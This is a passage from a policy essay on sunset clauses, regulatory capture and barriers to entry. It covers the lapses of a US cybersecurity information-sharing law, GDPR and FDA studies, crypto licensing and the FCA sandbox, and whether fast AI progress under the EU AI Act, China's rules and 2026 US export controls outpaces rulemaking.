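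Congress had done the same in 1998 and 2003, and in March 2024 it extended the act to 2031, again without revising it. The wording still had some use, because the benchmark applies to any gun however it is made, and a printed pistol without the block was already illegal. But Congress changed only the expiration date, even though it knew of a specific weakness and had a deadline.

### The cybersecurity law that lapsed

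The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they warn one another, or the government, about hacking threats, and keeps what they share out of public disclosure (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). Companies must remove personal information before sharing. Congress set the act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025.

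Congress also required inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal departments, to report jointly on the act every two years. In July 2025 GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the act had improved information sharing. But the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the number of participants in the government's automatic system for passing on signs of an attack had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, and that a single company supplied 89% of the entries in the public collection.

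The homeland security auditors published their findings four days before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expired. The joint report from all the departments came out on 18 December, 11 weeks after the expiry (Commerce OIG, *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, 2025).

The Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) used the auditors' figures to argue that the act should be allowed to end because industry groups and commercial services now share threat information better than the government does. The figures are a strong argument against the government's system but a weak one against the act, whose legal protections also cover sharing between private companies, including through those industry groups.

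Hardly anyone in Congress took up that argument. The obstacle was Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act. He has said he will accept a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a subject the act does not cover. A stopgap spending bill that included a short extension failed in the Senate, so the act expired on the night the government shut down.

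| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress revives it until 30 September, with retroactive effect |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending law extends it to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | House leaders propose another short extension |

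Sharing remained legal during the first gap, but companies lost the act's protection. Lawyers reviewed what their firms were sharing and with whom, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2025). Some drafted new agreements between companies or searched for software that automatically shared data. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) advised clients to keep sharing, with care, and to record their reasons.

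The damage seems to have been smaller than predicted. A legislative staffer had warned of an 80 to 90% fall in the flow of threat information, a figure that CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) repeats. About a month into the gap, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He wanted the act renewed, so he had no reason to play down the harm, although he credited his agency's reputation for the steady sharing.

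Michael Daniel, a co-author of the CNAS article, runs an alliance of companies that share threat data. A year after the first lapse, he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might be discouraging newcomers.

Habit may be part of the explanation. The article *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep influencing behaviour after it expires. Companies had spent ten years building contacts and routines, and many expected Congress to restore their protection, which it did. The effects of a six-week gap are therefore weak evidence of what a gap of several years would do.

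None of the extensions updated the act's text. The Congressional Research Service notes that its definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control equipment, home routers or AI. Daniel thinks the definitions could be read to cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to expand them to include attempts to copy a company's AI model by systematically questioning it. A House committee unanimously approved a bill with selected changes in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026.

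In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to renew the cyber information-sharing law for ten years. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the bill included a ten-year renewal and the Senate version did not. On 8 December the law was three days from expiring, and the House was proposing to extend it to 19 March 2027 along with the government's stopgap funding. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, expects Senator Maggie Hassan to lead the committee next year, when Democrats take control of the Senate. That may end the standoff, but the ten-year bill she has co-sponsored would renew the law without changing its text.

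### When expiry led to revision

| Law | Renewals that revised the text | Renewals that changed only the date |
|---|---|---|
| Internet tax ban | 2004, 2007, 2016 | 2001 and several in 2014–15 |
| Satellite licence | 1994, 1999, 2004, 2010, 2014, 2019 | Four in 2009–10 |
| Undetectable firearms | None | 1998, 2003, 2013, 2024 |
| Cybersecurity information sharing | None | 2025 and two in 2026 |

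Expiry dates made Congress vote on all four laws, but Congress revised only two. The dates may have had less to do with those revisions than it seems, since Congress often amends permanent laws too. However, the 180-day rule for e-mail had no expiry date, and the Senate never passed a bill to fix it. An expiry date would have forced the Senate to do something, though judging by the cybersecurity act, senators might only have changed the date.

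Evaluation helped when the evaluators looked for faults in the law itself. GAO's study of the tax ban identified a gap that Congress closed at the next renewal, and the Copyright Office reported on whether the satellite licence was still needed. The inspectors general mainly had to check whether agencies were carrying out the cybersecurity act, so their reports gave Congress little help with the act's wording. The firearms act required no evaluation before a renewal.

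The outcome also depended on the committee responsible. The satellite licence went back to the same committees every five years or so, where broadcasters and satellite companies each wanted changes and had reason to compromise. With the cybersecurity act, the committee chair could use the deadline to demand something unrelated. A sunset clause gives this power to anyone who can block a bill, because blocking the renewal ends the law.

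Lawmakers need a reason to avoid a lapse, but if a lapse would be too harmful, they can be discouraged from revising the law. In 2013 few senators wanted to risk making undetectable guns legal while they argued about steel parts. The cybersecurity act's lapses did little visible harm, and Congress could restore protection retroactively, so lawmakers were under less pressure to settle. A power can also remain in use after it expires. Section 702, an American surveillance law, expired earlier in 2026, but Matishak reports that the programme can run until March under its last annual court certification.

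The length of a renewal also mattered. No extension of less than two years changed anything in the four laws except the expiration date. Congress passed most of these short extensions as part of larger bills that it had to finish quickly.

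## Which kinds of regulation protect incumbents?

An up-to-date law can still protect established firms from newer rivals. It can do so in at least five ways:

- A fixed cost of compliance, such as a yearly audit, takes a larger share of a small firm's income.
- A licence keeps out firms that cannot afford to wait for it or to prove that they qualify.
- An exemption for existing businesses puts the burden on newcomers. The EU's crypto law, for example, gave companies already trading time to get a licence, but a new company needed one before it could open.
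- A standard built around current designs shuts out different ones, as Bennett Moses's imaginary rule on anti-lock brakes would.
- Established firms can influence the drafting of a rule, as Dickinson warns.

Suppose a new law costs every firm in an industry $1 million a year, whatever its size, and that firms earn $10 a year from each customer before paying for it. The law costs a firm with ten million customers 10 cents per customer, but it costs a firm with 50,000 customers $20 per customer, so the smaller firm loses $500,000 a year and closes. A new firm needs 100,000 customers to break even. The large firm may gain from the law. If three rivals with 50,000 customers each close and all their customers switch to the large firm, it earns an extra $1.5 million a year, more than the law costs it.

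Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but this gives firms near the threshold a reason not to grow. If the exemption covers firms with up to 100,000 customers, a firm of exactly that size would earn $1 million a year. With one more customer it would lose the exemption, and the cost of complying would take almost all of that profit. It would need 200,000 customers to earn $1 million again.

### Stigler's trucks

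The economist George Stigler built a theory of regulation around the fifth mechanism. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes his 1971 conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Part of his evidence came from the early 1930s, when American states limited the weight of trucks, a new technology that had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

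Stigler compared the states and found that they allowed heavier trucks where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, which trucks could not yet do cheaply. States also allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks. The railways had influence, but so did farmers, an organised group that wanted the new technology.

Delay can protect an older industry too. In 1966 the US Federal Communications Commission required cable television companies in the 100 largest markets to go through a hearing before they could carry distant stations, because it wanted to protect local broadcasters. It relaxed the policy in 1972 and dropped the limits on distant stations in 1980. The FAA's ban on commercial drones also protected helicopter photographers from cheaper competition until 2014, whether or not anyone intended that.

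### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires firms to limit the personal data they handle and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. Most websites use outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and video, and many of these suppliers handle personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. They loaded each home page as if from France, once just before the GDPR took effect and 13 times over the rest of 2018. Within a week, the average number of suppliers per site fell by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

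Market concentration rose by 17% over the same week. The researchers measured it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares and is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for website suppliers was low and rose only from 146 to 171, but without Google and Facebook it would have fallen slightly. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

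Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without consent notices, so website owners, rather than their visitors, probably chose the suppliers. The owners may have thought a famous supplier was less likely to get them into legal trouble, or just a better supplier.

The study's main weakness is that it has only one scan from before the law and no unaffected group for comparison, since the GDPR also covers foreign sites that target Europeans. Still, three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, which makes the law by far the most likely cause. The lasting effect is less certain, because the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018. In advertising, sites still used 6% fewer suppliers, and concentration was still 6% higher. But regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites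 may have stopped worrying about fines. Johnson and colleagues also had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported larger effects. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

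The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research. This figure is more telling than the loss of a third of all apps, which might matter little if hardly anyone used them. The summary also reports that the researchers surveyed 650 German developers and concluded that the law had made apps slower and more expensive to develop.

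Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue in a reply that the estimate of lost apps is probably too high, because the research lacks a control group and a key variable. This is a serious objection, since Google also removes apps that break its own rules. Those removals are less likely to explain the fall in new apps, but that finding still rests on a before-and-after comparison.

A law can protect large firms that opposed it. American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, yet two of the largest gained market share when it took effect. Fixed costs and websites' caution explain this much better than Stigler's theory does.

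### Approval before sale

Governments impose some of the largest fixed costs when they require approval before a product goes on sale. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) collects more than 70 estimates of the cost of approval for genetically modified crops in 16 countries. They range from $73,000 for one modification in one country to $35 million for permission to grow a crop in two countries and import it into five markets. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because companies treat their skill at getting approval as a trade secret.

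Approval costs have the strongest effect in small markets. Phillips and Williams cite estimates of $500,000 to $5 million for approving the first modified variety of a crop in a developing country. A company that earns $10 a year per hectare would need farmers to plant at least 5,000 hectares every year for ten years to recover even the lower sum. They think a company would probably fall short of this in at least 40 maize-growing countries.

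Approval costs may also have encouraged mergers. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rising Concentration in Agricultural Input Industries Influences New Farm Technologies* explains that seed companies wanted larger markets over which to spread the cost of approval. By 2018–20, Bayer and Corteva accounted for 72% of the American land planted with corn and 66% of the land planted with soybeans. But the same agency's *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power for Companies*, which is the source of those shares, emphasises another cause, stronger patents and similar rights. Companies gained those rights in the same decades as the approval rules, so the market shares don't show how much each contributed.

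Argentina's 2015 procedure lets many gene-edited products avoid the rules for modified organisms. This might save developers time and money. *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* estimates that bringing an edited crop to market would cost about $24.5 million and take up to 14 years under the rules for modified organisms, compared with $10.5 million and less than five years under the rules for ordinary crops.

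*Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compared products submitted under Argentina's new procedure with the modified organisms the country had already cleared. According to figures in *Evolution of the Canadian regulatory system for plant biotechnology*, multinationals accounted for 90% of the older group and 9% of the newer one, while the share of local companies and public research institutions rose from 8% to 59%.

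This large change is hard to interpret because the older group had completed the whole approval process, while the newer group had only asked whether the rules applied to them. Many of the edited products may never reach farmers. Gene editing is also cheaper for a small laboratory than the older methods, so the mix of applicants might have changed under any rules. Whelan and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

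### First-of-a-kind medical devices

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) studied how long the FDA takes to approve high-risk medical devices. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than later ones. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was. It was shorter where the FDA had published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of it came from officials not knowing how to judge a new kind of product.

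According to the Smith School of Business's summary of Stern's research, the share of firms short of money was 25% to 52% lower among makers of the first device of its kind than among those that followed. The delay may have deterred poorer firms from going first, although they may also be less able to invent a new kind of device. Either way, the process favoured firms that had the money to wait, rather than protecting whichever firm arrived first.

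*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examined what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for medical devices. Makers of high-risk devices must run clinical trials, and approval costs them $75 million on average. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show that their product is similar to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and favours designs that resemble existing ones. Makers of low-risk devices only register with the FDA.

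The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower class. Rogers compared these types with others that stayed where they were.

| | Moved from high to moderate risk | Moved from moderate to low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by firms with no approved device | Rose tenfold | Rose by 200% |
| Entry by firms with approved devices of another type | Rose fourfold | No effect |
| Serious injuries and deaths from defects | No significant change | Fell |

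The last row is surprising, but FDA approval also protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. When the FDA stopped requiring approval, manufacturers lost that protection and had more reason to make their products safe. Safety improved most at large firms, probably because a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. At one university hospital system, prices also fell by 40% for procedures that used devices moved from high to moderate risk.

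This is a rare direct comparison of approval with liability in court, and it supports Dickinson's preference for existing law. However, the FDA relaxes its requirements only after seeing how a type of device performs in patients, so the results don't show that a completely new kind of device could safely go on sale without approval.

### Who got the crypto licences

New York's BitLicense drove companies out of the state almost at once. Fortune (2015) reported that many start-ups left New York or stopped serving customers there rather than apply by the August deadline. Almost three years later, only five companies had a licence, and the exchanges Kraken and ShapeShift had left (Fortune, 2018). Cryptonewz's *BitLicense Recipients* (2020) lists 25 approved companies, six of which had a trust charter instead of a BitLicense. The law firm K&L Gates concluded that the rules had kept out most of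 the industry.

The early licence holders included Circle, Ripple and Coinbase, which were young companies but had raised a lot of money from investors. The licence therefore seems to have protected well-funded crypto companies from poorer ones, rather than protecting banks from crypto companies.

The number of licences does not show whether New York was wrong to keep other firms out. In 2019 the regulator refused a licence to the exchange Bittrex, saying, according to the law firm Orrick, that Bittrex had not shown the necessary responsibility, experience or character. Three years later Bittrex agreed to pay the US Treasury about $29 million for breaking anti-money-laundering rules and sanctions.

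The evidence from Europe is thinner. Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit the market* (June 2026) predicted a wave of departures. Hodge reported that thousands of firms missed the deadline, but some may have been dormant or dishonest, so their number does not measure how much competition Europe lost. The EU's law also helps small firms by requiring only one licence for the whole EU.

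### Did the British sandbox help newcomers?

A regulatory sandbox should reduce the fixed cost of compliance, because a case officer explains rules that a start-up would otherwise pay lawyers to explain. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) tested whether firms in the FCA's sandbox found it easier to raise money. The FCA accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied in the first five rounds, and the main analysis covers 56 of those accepted.

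The researchers compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more capital. Their chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by about half, from an average of 6.1%. The gains were larger for small and young firms, and smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law. This pattern is consistent with the sandbox replacing expensive advice.

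Selection could explain some of this. The FCA accepted fewer than a third of applicants and looked for promising products. Comparing only firms it eventually accepted removes part of the problem, but a firm may have applied when it was about to raise money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry was not random.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) matched sandbox firms with other fast-growing start-ups of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms were larger, with about 22 employees on average compared with 11, and they raised money more often. But they raised money no more often after entering the sandbox (16.2% of quarters) than before (19.6%). The result was similar when the researchers compared sandbox firms only with one another, which is close to the method Cornelli and colleagues used.

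Selection therefore probably explains much of the difference between sandbox firms and other start-ups. But the funding comparison included only 38 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and more of them raised money. This may be because other firms learned from the FCA's decisions, or because the FCA picked firms from industries that were about to grow.

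Neither team found any sign that the sandbox protected established firms, but neither measured its effect on them directly. Large banks could also take part, and Cornelli and colleagues excluded eight firms from their main analysis because they were, or belonged to, large or listed companies such as Lloyds and HSBC.

### Do broad principles favour large legal departments?

In theory, broad principles protect incumbents. A firm has to pay a lawyer to say what a principle requires, and the advice costs about the same whether the firm has a hundred customers or a million. A large firm is also better able than a small one to survive a long test case. LabMD, a medical laboratory, beat the FTC in court in 2018, but it had stopped testing samples in 2014, and its owner blamed the FTC.

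Two of the studies support the theory indirectly. Websites unsure how to comply with the GDPR tended to keep Google and drop smaller suppliers, and new kinds of medical device got through FDA review faster where the agency had published guidelines. Rogers, however, found that when the FDA replaced approval with the threat of lawsuits, new firms entered and established ones did not, even though liability for defective products rests on broad standards.

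Approval was expensive, though, and a short, clear rule might have let in even more firms. Johnson and colleagues, Stern, and Rogers did not compare the same duty written as a detailed rule and as a broad standard, so their results cannot settle the question. A broad duty with published examples of how to comply would probably suit small firms best, because they could copy an example or find a cheaper way to comply. But large firms are likely to offer their own practices as the examples.

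### Who lobbies when a law expires

Firms that benefit from a law have a reason to lobby for its renewal, but firms that the law has kept out of the market often do not exist, so nobody lobbies for them. When the satellite television licence was due to expire in 2019, established industries were on both sides of the debate. AT&T, which then owned the satellite company DirecTV, wanted Congress to renew the licence, and the broadcasters' association wanted it to lapse.

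Online services had more to gain from a change in the law. In December 2014, six months after Aereo lost in the Supreme Court, Congress renewed the satellite companies' licence but did not create one for services like Aereo's.

Lobbying by established firms does not prove that a law protects them from rivals. The 35 business groups that asked Congress to renew the cybersecurity act were defending legal protection that small companies can use as easily as large ones. A permanent law can protect incumbents without any lobbying, so an expiry date at least gives newcomers a chance to challenge it. None of these studies compares sunset clauses, sandboxes and broad principles in the same industry, so we cannot use them to rank the three by how well they let new firms in.

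### Liability shields and dominant platforms

A liability shield such as Section 230 should help new firms most, because one lawsuit can ruin them. The economist Josh Lerner found some support for this in copyright law. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision did not infringe copyright by storing programmes that its customers had chosen to record. Lerner compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud computing before and after the ruling. He estimated in 2011 that the ruling had brought American firms between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in two and a half years. Other differences between the two markets could account for part of that.

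Google and Facebook also grew up under Section 230 and still benefit from it, but weakening it would not necessarily help their rivals. Facebook supported the 2018 exception for sex-trafficking claims. Craigslist, a much smaller company, closed its personal ads within days of the vote in Congress. In 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed that platforms keep their protection only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful material, though he suggested asking less of smaller ones. Facebook already had such systems, and a new competitor would have to build or buy them.

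The conditions for getting a liability shield matter as much as the shield itself. Section 230 covers a new website from the day it opens. A medical device company gets its protection from lawsuits through FDA approval, so the shield goes to firms that can afford approval.

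## Does AI break the historical pattern?

AI changes much faster than small drones did while the FAA was writing its rule for them. A rule about AI could be out of date by the time an agency finishes it, even if the agency works without delay. Reluctance among lawmakers and officials explains much of the delay in the earlier cases, but the speed of the technology would then matter more.

### How much AI changes during one rulemaking

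METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long each task takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
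4. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people do.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

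The median major American rule in Cato's figures took 401 days, or 13.2 months. In that time the horizon would double almost 3.7 times, growing a little more than twelvefold, from 27 hours to about two months of full-time work. A technology that doubled every two years would grow by about half over the same period.

| Legal process | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes two years |
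|---|---|---|
| 30-day review of a new model | 1.2 times | 1.03 times |
| 90-day review | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| Median major US rule (401 days) | 12.6 times | 1.5 times |
| A statute that takes 39 months, like the EU's AI Act | About 1,800 times | 3.1 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last 39 months, so the figure of 1,800 is not a forecast. The twelvefold figure is more secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10%, growth over the 401 days would be between tenfold and 17-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

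Tenfold increases in AI's time horizon are not all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But the irregularity is mostly below 30 minutes, and current models are far beyond that.

### Task length and harm

Harm from AI depends partly on who uses a model, for what purpose and with which safeguards, so growth in the time horizon does not measure growth in harm. Cloning a voice to defraud someone's grandmother does not require a model that can do a 27-hour task. A law that makes chatbots identify themselves as machines works equally well for models with one-hour and 27-hour horizons. Rapid progress mainly threatens rules that depend on what models can do, such as a list of dangerous abilities to test for.

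METR's tasks also suit AI better than most work does, because they are self-contained and software can check the answers. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Ramez Naam, an American technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task AI can complete at work. He used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The length of task that AI completed 80% of the time was 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than benchmark scores implied for the same models. He says OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts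 suggested. But his benchmark figures are estimates converted from a different index, not METR measurements. If he is right about the growth, a rule based on how people actually use AI would become outdated more slowly than the twelvefold figure suggests.

Slow growth in average ability can still produce a sudden danger. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Governments had to respond to that one ability, whatever the model's average performance on other tasks.

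### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot.

That scheme had no obvious place for a model that can screen job applicants, write poems and explain chemistry. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Developers must document these models, and those who make the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

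Very few models had passed that threshold when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, so the legislators had anticipated this problem.

The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication, less than the EU's data protection law, even though legislators had to rewrite it halfway through. They have since postponed part of it, and in June 2026 Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

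| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Most duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

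The EU AI Act amendments gave companies 16 more months to comply with the duties for the listed uses, including risk management and human oversight, but did not change those duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments also widened restrictions on sexual deepfakes and simplified duties for small organisations.

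The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators wrote in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared, took effect on schedule. The postponed duties cover uses that the Commission had already listed in 2021. The main official reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, though companies had also lobbied for lighter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the delay only gives Brussels more time and leaves the act's real faults in place. If she is right, the act's problem is that it demands too much of high-risk systems, which would be true even if the technology had developed more slowly.

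### China's rules on generative AI

China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that July. They took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch. Chinese officials had issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images and voices, five days before ChatGPT appeared.

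The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must respect intellectual property, protect users' data, label AI-generated images and video, and make sure its service upholds "core socialist values". Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which was probably impossible. The final version only requires them to take effective steps to improve its quality, and it exempts research and internal use. Baidu, a Chinese search company, opened its chatbot to the general public two weeks after the measures took effect.

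The regulator could move this quickly because it needed no vote in the legislature and had little reason to fear a lawsuit. It could also rely on existing data and cybersecurity laws and on a register of algorithms it had opened in 2022. Much of the purpose was political censorship, which the government already knew how to do. China's speed is good evidence that a government can keep up with AI, but democratic governments could not copy the method without giving up the checks that slow them down.

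| Generative AI | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 2020 (GPT-3) | 2020 | 2020 |
| First wide commercial use | Late 2022 | 2023 | Late 2022 |
| First legal response of any kind | 2021 (AI Act proposal) | 2022 (deep synthesis rules) | 2023 (copyright guidance) |
| First binding tailored law | 2024 | 2023 | 2024 (Utah); no general federal law by December 2026 |

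The first row is open to argument, because GPT-3's developers had already demonstrated weaker models. Europe and some American states had tailored laws within about two years of AI's wide commercial use. By these dates, the law has responded to AI unusually early, faster than the EU responded to crypto and much faster than Britain responded to IVF.

### Different in kind?

Like a single AI model, electricity and the internet can serve thousands of purposes, and one law, Section 230, applies to websites of almost every kind. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Biologists in 1974 did not know what recombinant bacteria would do either, and they paused before running experiments to find out.

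The strongest reason to think AI differs in kind from earlier technologies is that it can speed up its own development. Newsroom America reports that, according to a November METR study, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The effect is not entirely new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but none of the earlier technologies came close to this. If the effect keeps growing, the doubling time will shorten, and a rulemaking that takes a fixed amount of time will fall further behind each year.

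### Nineteen days in June

Congress has passed no general statute on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, but in 2026 the Trump administration used existing law to control the release of several of them.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a draft White House order that invited companies to give the government early access to new models for up to 90 days, so that officials could find security problems. On 21 May, Trump cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, after a phone call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a White House without a settled process would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model arrived.

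Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. FAS, the science policy group, describes it as the first federal review framework for frontier models and says it allows up to 30 days for review. The order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, its public version, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the controls a "chaotic" ban on foreign users. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans, which would explain why everyone lost access. The government let Anthropic restore the models on 1 July.

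The government imposed the controls about two months after Anthropic first described what Mythos could do, and they lasted 19 days. No American rulemaking in this history was as quick. Congress had made this speed possible in 2018 by exempting export controls from public comment and most court review.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise describes the result as involuntary licensing.

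### What the speed cost

The administration finished its review framework in early August and was still keeping it secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. The draft order had put the National Security Agency in charge of a classified test to decide which models counted. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the signed order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

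Because the negotiations were secret, nobody outside them can tell what changed between 12 June, when officials considered Fable too dangerous for foreigners to use, and 1 July, when they no longer did. The next developer therefore cannot learn from the case how to make a model that officials will accept. A company also cannot check whether the government treats its rivals the same way. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or giving one political party early access before an election. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but a secret framework would make such evidence hard to find.

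Industry also lost predictability. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted a return to the kind of regulation they had disliked under President Biden. Firms large enough to negotiate directly with the White House probably cope best.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

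Italy showed that regulators can act quickly without this much secrecy. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, its data protection authority also used existing law, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The authority published the order, including its reasons, and then a list of conditions. OpenAI met enough of them to return within a month.

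### Existing law and regulatory debt

John Chisholm, writing for a free-market foundation in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, would rely on general law instead of emergency powers. He points out that fraud, negligence, civil rights and securities law have no exemption for AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm's position is close to Dickinson's, but he allows new rules for dangers that seem to need them before anyone is hurt, provided lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short, and write a remedy that fits.

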